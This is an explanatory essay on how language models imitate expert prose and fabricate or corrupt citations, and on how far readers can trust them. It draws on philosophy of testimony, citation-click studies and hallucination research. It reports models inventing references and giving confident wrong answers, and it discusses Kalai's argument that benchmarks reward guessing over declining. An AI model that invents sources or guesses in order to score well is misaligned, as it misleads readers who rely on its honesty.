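# Text that sounds expert: how language models imitate expertise and invent references, and how far to trust them

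## Why readers rely on signs of expertise

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and then train further to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They can write about medicine, law or physics in the style of a specialist, with the technical terms, caveats and references to published work that readers expect. Some of what they write is false, and some of the works they cite do not exist. Researchers call a plausible false statement produced by a language model a hallucination.

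How far to trust text that sounds expert depends on both the models and how people read. Readers accepted expert writing without checking it long before chatbots existed, and they usually had no alternative.

### Dependence on experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophy article on the authority of experts, begins with things Hardwig believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and in some cases he doubted that he had the ability. For example, he accepted relativity physics, but he had struggled with freshman calculus and could not read the articles that support it.

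Hardwig's argument concerns an expert, A, who has good reasons to believe a proposition p, and a layperson, B, who lacks those reasons but has good reasons to believe that A has them. Hardwig held that B's belief in p is rational, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its results or understand them. B's reasons concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for p itself. B can check on A by asking a third person, C, who knows the field, but this only lengthens the chain of authority. The chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

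Hardwig argued that anyone who tried to think for himself on every question would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than a person who deferred to experts. This was his reply to the objection that a responsible person should think for himself. He pointed out that experts defer too, and described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years in total collecting its data, and many of the 99 would not know how the team had reached a given number in the paper. He also observed that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority.

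### Choosing which expert to believe

All this leaves B with the problem of picking the right A. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, posed it in a hard form: two experts disagree, and the novice has no opinions about the field that he can use to judge between them. Goldman thought that Hardwig had made the novice's trust look blinder than it has to be. A novice may lack both experts' reasons and still have reasons of his own for thinking that one of them is better informed. Goldman listed five places to look for them:

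- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Only the arguments can appear in full on a page of text, and they are hard for a novice to use. Many of their premises are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. A novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's points, and if one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman gave much less weight to quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too, and he warned that stylistic polish is not a true indicator of expertise. This warning applies even more to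 language models, because they produce polished prose on almost any subject.

A page can report that other experts agree, usually by citing them, but the number who agree may mean little. Goldman showed this with probabilities. Suppose the novice learns that expert X believes a hypothesis H. He should multiply his odds on H by the ratio

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false).

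If he then learns that Y believes H too, he should multiply again, by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

When Y believes whatever X believes, both of these last probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often whether H is true or false. Y's agreement supports H only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right.

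Readers must look mostly outside the text for the other three kinds of evidence. An author can print a degree or a university under the title, but the reader has to ask the university whether the degree is real. Authors can also disclose who paid for their work, which is useful to know. Goldman cited a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company funding. But readers of the text see only what the author chose to disclose. Track records, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence, take time and outside knowledge to check. His example was a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. A layperson cannot tell today whether the prediction is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can. Novices have good reason to believe a forecaster who has repeatedly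 been right in this way, provided they know who made the earlier forecasts.

### What a citation does for a reader

A writer who cites a source implicitly promises that the claim rests on something outside the text that the reader can check. Wikipedia's policy requires that readers be able to check that its information comes from a reliable source, but very few do. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged four weeks of readers' clicks on the English edition and found that 0.29% of page views led to a click on a reference. Nobody clicked on 93% of the cited links in that time. Readers clicked more often on references in short and low-quality articles, which suggests that they mostly open a reference to find information the article lacks rather than to check its claims.

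Readers of AI-written answers behave much the same way. Google places an AI-written summary, with sources, above some of its search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. The true figure may be a little higher, because the count covers only the first three sources in each summary. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with this task, the students opened few of the sources. The click rate was about 12% for ChatGPT, where they used the references most, yet average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems. The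 percentages are rough because the study had so few students.

Citations also raise trust among people who never look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Participants checked citations in just under 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976), even though moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as a check. They trusted answers with citations more, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Citations raised trust even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions, though participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones.

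How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions. GPT-5 ranked second for how often it gave citations but fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked last for citations but third for accuracy.

Scholars are not much more careful. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints in citations to a famous physics paper that had been cited about 4,300 times. They counted 196 misprints, of which only 45 were distinct, and one occurred 78 times. Two people will hardly ever make the same mistake in a page number by chance, so most of the repeats must come from authors copying one another's reference lists. The ratio of distinct to total misprints gives a first estimate that 23% of citing authors had read the original, and a fuller model led Simkin and Roychowdhury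 to conclude that only about 20% had. This conclusion is weaker than the evidence for copying, since a person can copy a reference and also read the work. *Theory of citing* (2011), which draws on misprints in citations to twelve high-profile papers, puts the share of copied citations at 70 to 90%. By Goldman's reasoning, many papers citing the same source may then carry little more weight than the first of them.

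A citation can still be useful to a reader who doesn't check it, because a writer who invents a source risks being caught by someone who does. But this protection depends on the writer having something to lose and on someone checking occasionally.

### How a language model produces a reference

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a huge quantity of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model to answer questions usefully and, often, to make fewer false statements. The finished model answers a user's question by computing the probabilities for the next token, picking one of the more likely tokens,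 adding it to the text and repeating the process until the answer is complete. Many chatbots can also search documents or the web first and answer from what they find, which is called retrieval.

Pretraining text is not labeled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains how this affects the errors that models make. Errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow because both follow consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't predict it from any amount of other text.

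A reference combines a regular form with facts that follow no pattern. The form consists of surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume number and perhaps a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article). A model learns this form thoroughly from the vast number of examples in its training text, and it also learns which surnames, title words and journals are common in a given field. But it can't work out from these patterns whether two particular people published a particular article in 2014, and that fact may occur in the training text once or not at all. A model can therefore combine plausible surnames, a plausible title and a journal that prints such articles into a reference to an article that may not exist.

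For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The first gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. The second gave one about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and the third gave one about learning to play games, from MIT in 2007. Each answer looked like a real dissertation reference, but all three titles and years were wrong.

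Kalai and his co-authors attribute the errors to fitting a program to the overall distribution of text, whatever the program's design. They reject the explanation that models err because they write one word at a time, since human speakers do too. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that the parts of a reference can go wrong separately. Detectors that used a model's internal activity to find errors in one part, such as the author or the year, did little better than chance on the other parts.

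Giving models web search does not fully solve this, even though the correct details are on record. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models web search and asked them for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous older ones. The models seem to have relied heavily on what they learned in training, even when they could search.

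### Three kinds of source error

The examples below show three ways a citation can fail. They are invented, including the people and publications in them. In each, a text cites a source for the claim that short naps improve memory.

- *Fabricated reference:* a citation to a work that does not exist. The text cites "Marlowe and Okafor (2019), Afternoon Napping and Recall in Night Porters, *Journal of Applied Rest Studies*". There is no such article and no such journal.
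- *Corrupted reference:* a citation to a real work with wrong details. Petra Lindqvist did write an article on naps and memory in 2016, alone. The text gives her two co-authors, and its identifier leads to an article on soil chemistry.
- *Unsupported citation:* a citation to a real work that does not say what the text cites it for. Every detail of Lindqvist's article is right, but she found that naps made no difference.

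The first two can be hard to tell apart. Rao and Callison-Burch found that some entries had only one wrong detail, while others had the wrong author, title and venue, which makes it hard to say which real work the entry is about. Corrupted references are also much older than language models, as the copied misprints show.

These errors take different amounts of skill to detect. Anyone with a library catalogue can search for a fabricated reference and fail to find it, or compare a corrupted one with the publisher's record. To catch an unsupported citation, the reader must read and understand the cited work, which a novice may be unable to do for the reasons Hardwig gave.

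### Three views of what such text deserves

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer, asked in Communications of the ACM whether a chatbot can give testimony. Writers have taken roughly three positions on the trust a model's text deserves.

According to the imitation view, models reproduce the language of experts without the understanding behind it. If this is right, an expert tone and a full set of footnotes are no evidence that a model knows its subject, though they would be some evidence that a human writer does.

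On the guessing view, hallucinations are guesses under uncertainty, which developers can measure and reduce. Kalai and his co-authors argue that models keep guessing because most tests give no credit for declining to answer when they lack the knowledge.

According to the accountability view, readers should place their trust in the person or institution that answers for a text, not in the process that produced it. If a lawyer files a brief with a fabricated reference, the lawyer is at fault, whichever program wrote the sentence.

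Supporters of the three views can agree on a good deal, including that fabricated references exist and do harm. They disagree about how often models get sources wrong and whether the rate is falling, and these questions bear most directly on the guessing view. The accountability view depends on authors, publishers and courts catching the errors in practice. Two other questions are whether readers can notice unsound text without help, and whether learning that a person or a model wrote it tells them anything.

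## The view that models imitate expertise without having it

People who hold the imitation view accept that a chatbot can write a correct paragraph about physics, but deny that this shows it has mastered the subject. Some point to what models learn from, and others to how people become experts or to mistakes that a competent person would hardly ever make.

### Form and meaning

The best-known argument is older than ChatGPT. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguished the form of language, which is anything observable such as marks on a page or sounds, from its meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people want to get across:

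M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents that speakers can use them to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Intents usually concern things outside language, such as an actual window when someone says "Open the window!" Text alone supplies many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn how the two are related. More text would not help, since it only adds expressions.

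They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied that way to similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she assumes someone meant it. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and can't help her.

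Bender and Koller asked the bear question of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice when asked questions like this, so the story is now a poor guide to where models will fail.

The argument behind the story may still hold, but it applies to fewer systems than it seems to. Bender and Koller used "language model" only for systems that learn purely by predicting text, and they accepted that other training data can carry meaning. They argued, for example, that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could not learn to run one if it never saw what any program did when it ran. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to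 interpret these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some link between the text and something beyond it. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and often on images and the results of running code, so few chatbots in use today have learned from form alone.

Bender later applied the argument to scientific writing. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) collected the opinions of four groups of researchers, one of which was Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West. They pointed out that a literature review by a human author assures readers that the author knows the field. They wrote that a model produces the claims first and then predicts which citations might go with them. This description fits a model answering from its training better than one that searches for and reads documents before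 writing. Another group, led by Eric Schulz, preferred to treat models as knowledgeable research assistants whose work needs checking, and noted that people also make errors, plagiarize and fabricate.

### What specialists know but have not written down

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, holds the imitation view for a different reason. He argues that expertise rests on tacit knowledge, which specialists acquire by working and talking with one another and often never write down.

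Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of a type of gas laser. Many scientists who tried to build one from circuit diagrams put its heavy capacitor on the bench, which made one of the leads too long for the laser to work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to copy its layout, with the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. That kept the lead short, so they could succeed without knowing why the length mattered. The explanation became widely known only later. Collins and Thorne think new knowledge generally develops like this, beginning in conversation within small groups and reaching print once the experts largely agree. If so, a model trained on text would do best on settled questions and worst on new ones.

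Specialists also learn what not to read. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them remarked that the professor knew how to write a scientific paper, but they recognized the paper as fringe work and chose not to study it. They had never heard of the professor or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, the style seemed wrong, and the paper belonged to a kind of attack on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously. Someone outside the field would probably have missed these signs and seen only a journal paper with equations, written by a professor.

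Collins and Thorne argue that models lack this kind of judgment because they have no access to the conversations in which physicists acquire it. This argument is less certain than the story itself, because an author's record and a journal's citation patterns are on the internet, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from text alone. They reply that a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider a strange idea because they respect the person who proposed it.

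Collins and Thorne also tested models on the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a game show contestant faces three doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant chooses door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should switch, because the car is behind A with probability 1/3 and behind B with probability 2/3. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, ChatGPT handled this version correctly. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed the glass doors online by then, or that developers had added a correction, but they have no direct evidence of either.

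In April 2025 they tried a version in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models they asked recommended switching. None considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, though all ten people whose answers they used did. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which holds one with probability 2/3.

This striking contrast comes from a comparison that favored the people. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to them, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. The researchers also discarded four of the 14 replies, including two that gave an answer without any explanation. The question leaves out what the contestant wants, so "switch" is a reasonable reply.

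Collins and Thorne predicted that models would cope with this puzzle too within a year or two of its publication, because people would write about it. This makes their explanation hard to test with puzzles, since they can attribute any later success to something people wrote. Success on a problem that no one had solved in writing would be much better evidence against their explanation.

### Fluent answers from fringe physics

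Collins has also tried to show how little readers can tell about an answer's source from its fluency. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), two physicists picked ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory. The papers came from viXra, a repository of work outside the scientific mainstream. The team set up a chatbot for each field using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave it the ten papers on that field and told it to treat them as authoritative, without retraining the model.

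The physicists then put 11 questions to these chatbots and to the unmodified GPT-5.1, and each marked every answer out of ten for correctness. The unmodified model scored between 6 and 10 every time. The fringe chatbots scored zero or close to it, and the one on gravitational waves scored 2 at best. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the most efficient ways of packing objects together. The unmodified model gave the mainstream answer, that this has no basis in theory. The fringe chatbot answered that it can and described the packing models involved, and both physicists gave that answer zero. The team members who were not physicists said they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

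Collins and colleagues call this a demonstration, which is fair. Eleven questions in two fields are enough to show that a chatbot can give fluent, detailed answers that are almost entirely wrong, but not how often people encounter such chatbots. The team had no reason to think that anyone does, and they didn't test whether the public would believe the answers.

The result is also weaker evidence about the chatbots' judgment than about their fluency. Their instructions were not to compare the fringe papers with mainstream physics, so they had no chance to reject the papers. A human assistant with the same instructions might have written much the same answers. The unmodified model gave mostly correct answers without having spent time among physicists. Collins and his co-authors attribute this to the dominance of mainstream physics on the internet.

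They also describe a smaller test that bears more directly on judgment. They asked several models to write up for a physics journal the discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. None noticed that LIGO, the detector in the question, could not have identified a system containing such a heavy black hole.

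### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Teachers can find out whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same method works for models. They argued that it works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

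They stated the argument formally. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of strings S for which the following holds:

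if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets every item in S right must therefore understand the concept, but a model might not, because its interpretation f may lie outside F_h. Mancoridis and her co-authors use the term potemkin understanding, after the false villages of the Russian legend, for cases where a model gets everything in S right but f still differs from f*. In that case, exams written for people are not valid tests of whether a model understands.

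To test for this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, generating new ones and editing existing ones. The table shows the failure rates. Classification has a different scale, on which 1 means a model did no better than chance.

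| Task | All models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The classification figure of 0.55 is relative to guessing, which would be wrong half the time, so it means that models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

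But they supported their claim about people with examples and did not report how people scored on the same tasks. Some of the failures may also be slips. A person who understands sonnets can still write a bad line when asked for one that meets several conditions.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for models from late 2026. Two further tests included o1-mini and o3-mini, small OpenAI models that work through a problem before answering, with mixed results. In the first test, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. In the second, each model wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded its own answers. On a scale where 1 is again chance, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's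 0.46. Models that reason before answering may have become more consistent without becoming much better at using the concepts they can define.

### Speech that is indifferent to truth

Some philosophers have described the same gap as a matter of attitude. Harry Frankfurt, who made bullshit a subject of philosophy, held that a person bullshits by asserting something without caring whether it is true and hiding that indifference. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to language models in 2024, as Wyatt recounts in *Output first*. They thought "hallucination" was the wrong word for a model's false statements, and they distinguished soft bullshit from hard. Both involve indifference to the truth of what is said, but only hard bullshit includes an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to.

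The three philosophers think models produce at least soft bullshit. If a model has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they presumably come from training that rewards likely text, which is often true but doesn't have to be. The philosophers left open whether models produce hard bullshit, which depends on whether it makes sense to attribute to them an intention to mislead.

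David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied in 2025 that philosophers should apply the word "bullshit" to what a model produces, whatever the process behind it. Wyatt sets out their three reasons. First, developers train many models to give correct answers, so it is misleading to call those models wholly indifferent to truth. (Researchers have also found signals inside models that partly track whether the model knows an answer.) Second, the comparison with a human bullshitter is doubtful, because a person could care about the truth and a model perhaps could not. Third, if the process alone makes something bullshit, everything a model writes is bullshit, including the parts that are correct and useful.

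Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have to call both answers bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit only if it does nothing to advance the inquiry's aims, which makes the invented list bullshit but not the review. He considers Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons strong but not decisive, since someone could still develop a better account based on the process.

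Gunkel and Coghlan seem right that a word that applies equally to the list and the review doesn't help a reader decide which one to believe. But under their alternative, readers would have to look up the five articles before they could call the list bullshit, and by then they would no longer need the word. To decide in advance how far to trust a model, they need to know how often it produces bullshit. Wyatt comes close to this when he defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a model does so on a given kind of task can be measured, and the result does not depend on whether the model cares about truth.

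### Tacit knowledge inside a model

The philosopher Céline Budding defends the claim that models can know things, using a different sense of "tacit knowledge" from Collins's. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes hers from Martin Davies. In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it does the work of the rule, even though no one could find the rule written there. He set three conditions:

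- *Semantic description:* the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity:* inputs that concern the same fact go through a common internal mechanism. If a network has simply memorized each question and answer separately, it fails this condition.
- *Syntactic structure:* such inputs share a property that leads them to the common mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition, because a network represents the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that similar representations are enough. Language models represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity may be all the models need to process those words in the same way.

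Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts inside a model. In one of her examples, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then answers "Berlin" to differently worded questions about where the tower is, and its description of a walk to the tower includes passing the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had only memorized separate sentences, changing one would not have changed these other answers.

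Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The experiments used GPT-J, an early model, and some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or changed unrelated answers. Other researchers later found that edits in different parts of the model worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng's team had located the fact.

Even so, her argument is a good reply to the view that a model contains only associations between strings of words. It does not answer Collins, because a mechanism that links a tower to a city does not replace years of conversation with physicists. It also does little to justify trust, because after the edit the model had the same kind of systematic mechanism as before, but what it "knew" was false.

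### A proof that computers have checked

Mathematics provides a harder test of the imitation view. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for more than 160 years. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid.

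There was no proof in the literature for Claude to repeat, so this is evidence of a kind that the Monty Hall puzzles could not provide. Collins and Thorne wrote that models equal doctoral students in searching the literature but not in original thought. The claim about original thought is no longer true, at least in mathematics.

They made an exception for fields they call hypernormal, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving puzzles under fixed rules. They expected computers to contribute there. A defender of their view could say that formal proof is such a field, and that Alpöge supplied some of the judgment. But if the most famous open problem in mathematics counts as such a puzzle, a model can do a great deal without the tacit knowledge that Collins describes.

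The proof is easier to reconcile with Bender and Koller's argument. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so a model that works with one receives information beyond the form of the text, much as it would from unit tests. Bender and Koller could accept that such a model learns what statements in Lean mean and still deny that it learns what people mean by English sentences. They argued similarly in 2020 that if models learned to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages, this might show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

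Someone who reasons like this can deny that a model understands, however competent it is, so success in mathematics can't refute the claim. But the claim then gives readers no reason to expect errors, and so no reason to distrust the text. The imitation view can help them only if it predicts particular failures.

Accepting the proof also did not require believing that Claude understands mathematics. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quoted the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library as having "full confidence" in the proof. Their confidence came from the programs that had checked it. Alpöge had published no explanation in ordinary language, and mathematicians could not yet follow the argument or learn from it. Hardwig required a chain of trust to end with a person who has the evidence, but this chain ended with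 programs that had checked the evidence, which perhaps no person had understood.

Most expert writing has no equivalent of Lean. No program can confirm that a medical summary applies the right guideline to the right patient, and a catalogue search can confirm only that a cited work exists. The proof shows what models can achieve when an external check catches their mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how well they will do without one.

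### Errors that rarity does not explain

If models are simply unreliable about rare facts, they should make mistakes mainly on matters that seldom appear in their training text. Invented references to obscure articles fit this explanation and the imitation view equally well, so errors about familiar things are better evidence of which is right.

Collins and Thorne discuss two examples that the writer Nikhil Anand collected from GPT-4o. In a famous thought experiment by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, a cat in a box with a radioactive substance has an even chance of surviving. Anand asked about a cat that was already dead when it went into the box, and GPT-4o put the chance that it was alive a day later at 50%. He also changed an old puzzle in which a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. In his version there was only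 a goat. The farmer could have rowed it across in one trip, but GPT-4o proposed a series of crossings.

The question contained everything needed to answer it, so these mistakes did not depend on rare facts. They seem to have happened because the standard versions are so common. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, a machine-learning term for a model's tendency to give the usual answer even when the details of the question rule it out. The misused definitions are similar, as many of the concepts were ones that any textbook explains. Citations of famous works for things they do not say are similar too. If a model produces a claim first and a plausible citation afterwards, it could make this mistake even with a work that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

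The claim that models lack understanding therefore predicts errors that the claim that they are often wrong about rare facts does not. But the clearest examples come from old models, and ChatGPT's later success with the glass doors shows that models can overcome individual failures of this kind. Overshadowing also explains several of these errors without any claim about understanding.

The difference affects how developers might reduce errors. A model that lacks a rare fact can decline to answer if it can detect the gap. GPT-4o had plenty of information about Schrödinger's cat but gave the usual answer even though the question was different, so there may have been no gap to detect.

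## The view that invented facts are guesses that can be reduced

The guessing view applies most directly when a model lacks the information it needs. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave two reasons why models make things up in such cases. Pretraining makes some errors statistically unavoidable, even if everything in the training text is true. Later training could remove many of these errors, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

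### Writing an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that often misjudges whether answers are valid must make even more errors when it writes answers itself.

In the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, a program has to label texts as valid or as errors. Half the texts come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are drawn at random from the set of plausible texts that contain an error.

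Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of texts that this method mislabels err_iiv, and the probability that the model writes an error err. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid to erroneous texts, is usually tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output and real training text fall in the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|.

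The proof treats the two possible mislabelings separately:

- *An error labeled valid.* The model gives this text a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- *A valid text labeled an error.* Some training text falls among the texts that the model rates low, and the model's own output falls there about equally often, with δ covering any difference. Valid texts can make up only a little of this output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

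Birthdays make a convenient example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose that a model mislabels 15% of the dates in the judging task and that δ is 0.02. These two figures are invented for illustration. The model must then write a wrong date at least this often:

2 × 0.15 − 1/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.28.

If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, the ratio becomes 2/364 and the result is 0.27.

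In an extreme case, the bound can be very close to the actual error rate. A model that has no information about someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the method rejects every date, including the right one, and mislabels half the examples in the judging task. With δ at zero, the bound is 363/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

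The bound is weak if δ is large, so Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should keep it small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. For a language model, δ measures miscalibration, and it equals the slope of the training loss (which pretraining minimizes) as one starts to scale all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If the slope is not zero, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so pretraining has not yet minimized it. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training with reinforcement learning.

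The bound also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. They blamed a poor fit between model and task, since models process text in tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues also list questions that differ from anything common in the training text as a source of error, which fits GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat. But the bound does not show that such errors are guesses, since a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

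### Facts that appear only once

In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They proved that a calibrated model will state falsehoods of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

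The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%, because the species caught once indicate how many others the naturalist has missed. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many similar facts are absent. A calibrated model gives these absent facts about the right total probability, but it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods that look like them.

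Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can decline. For N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

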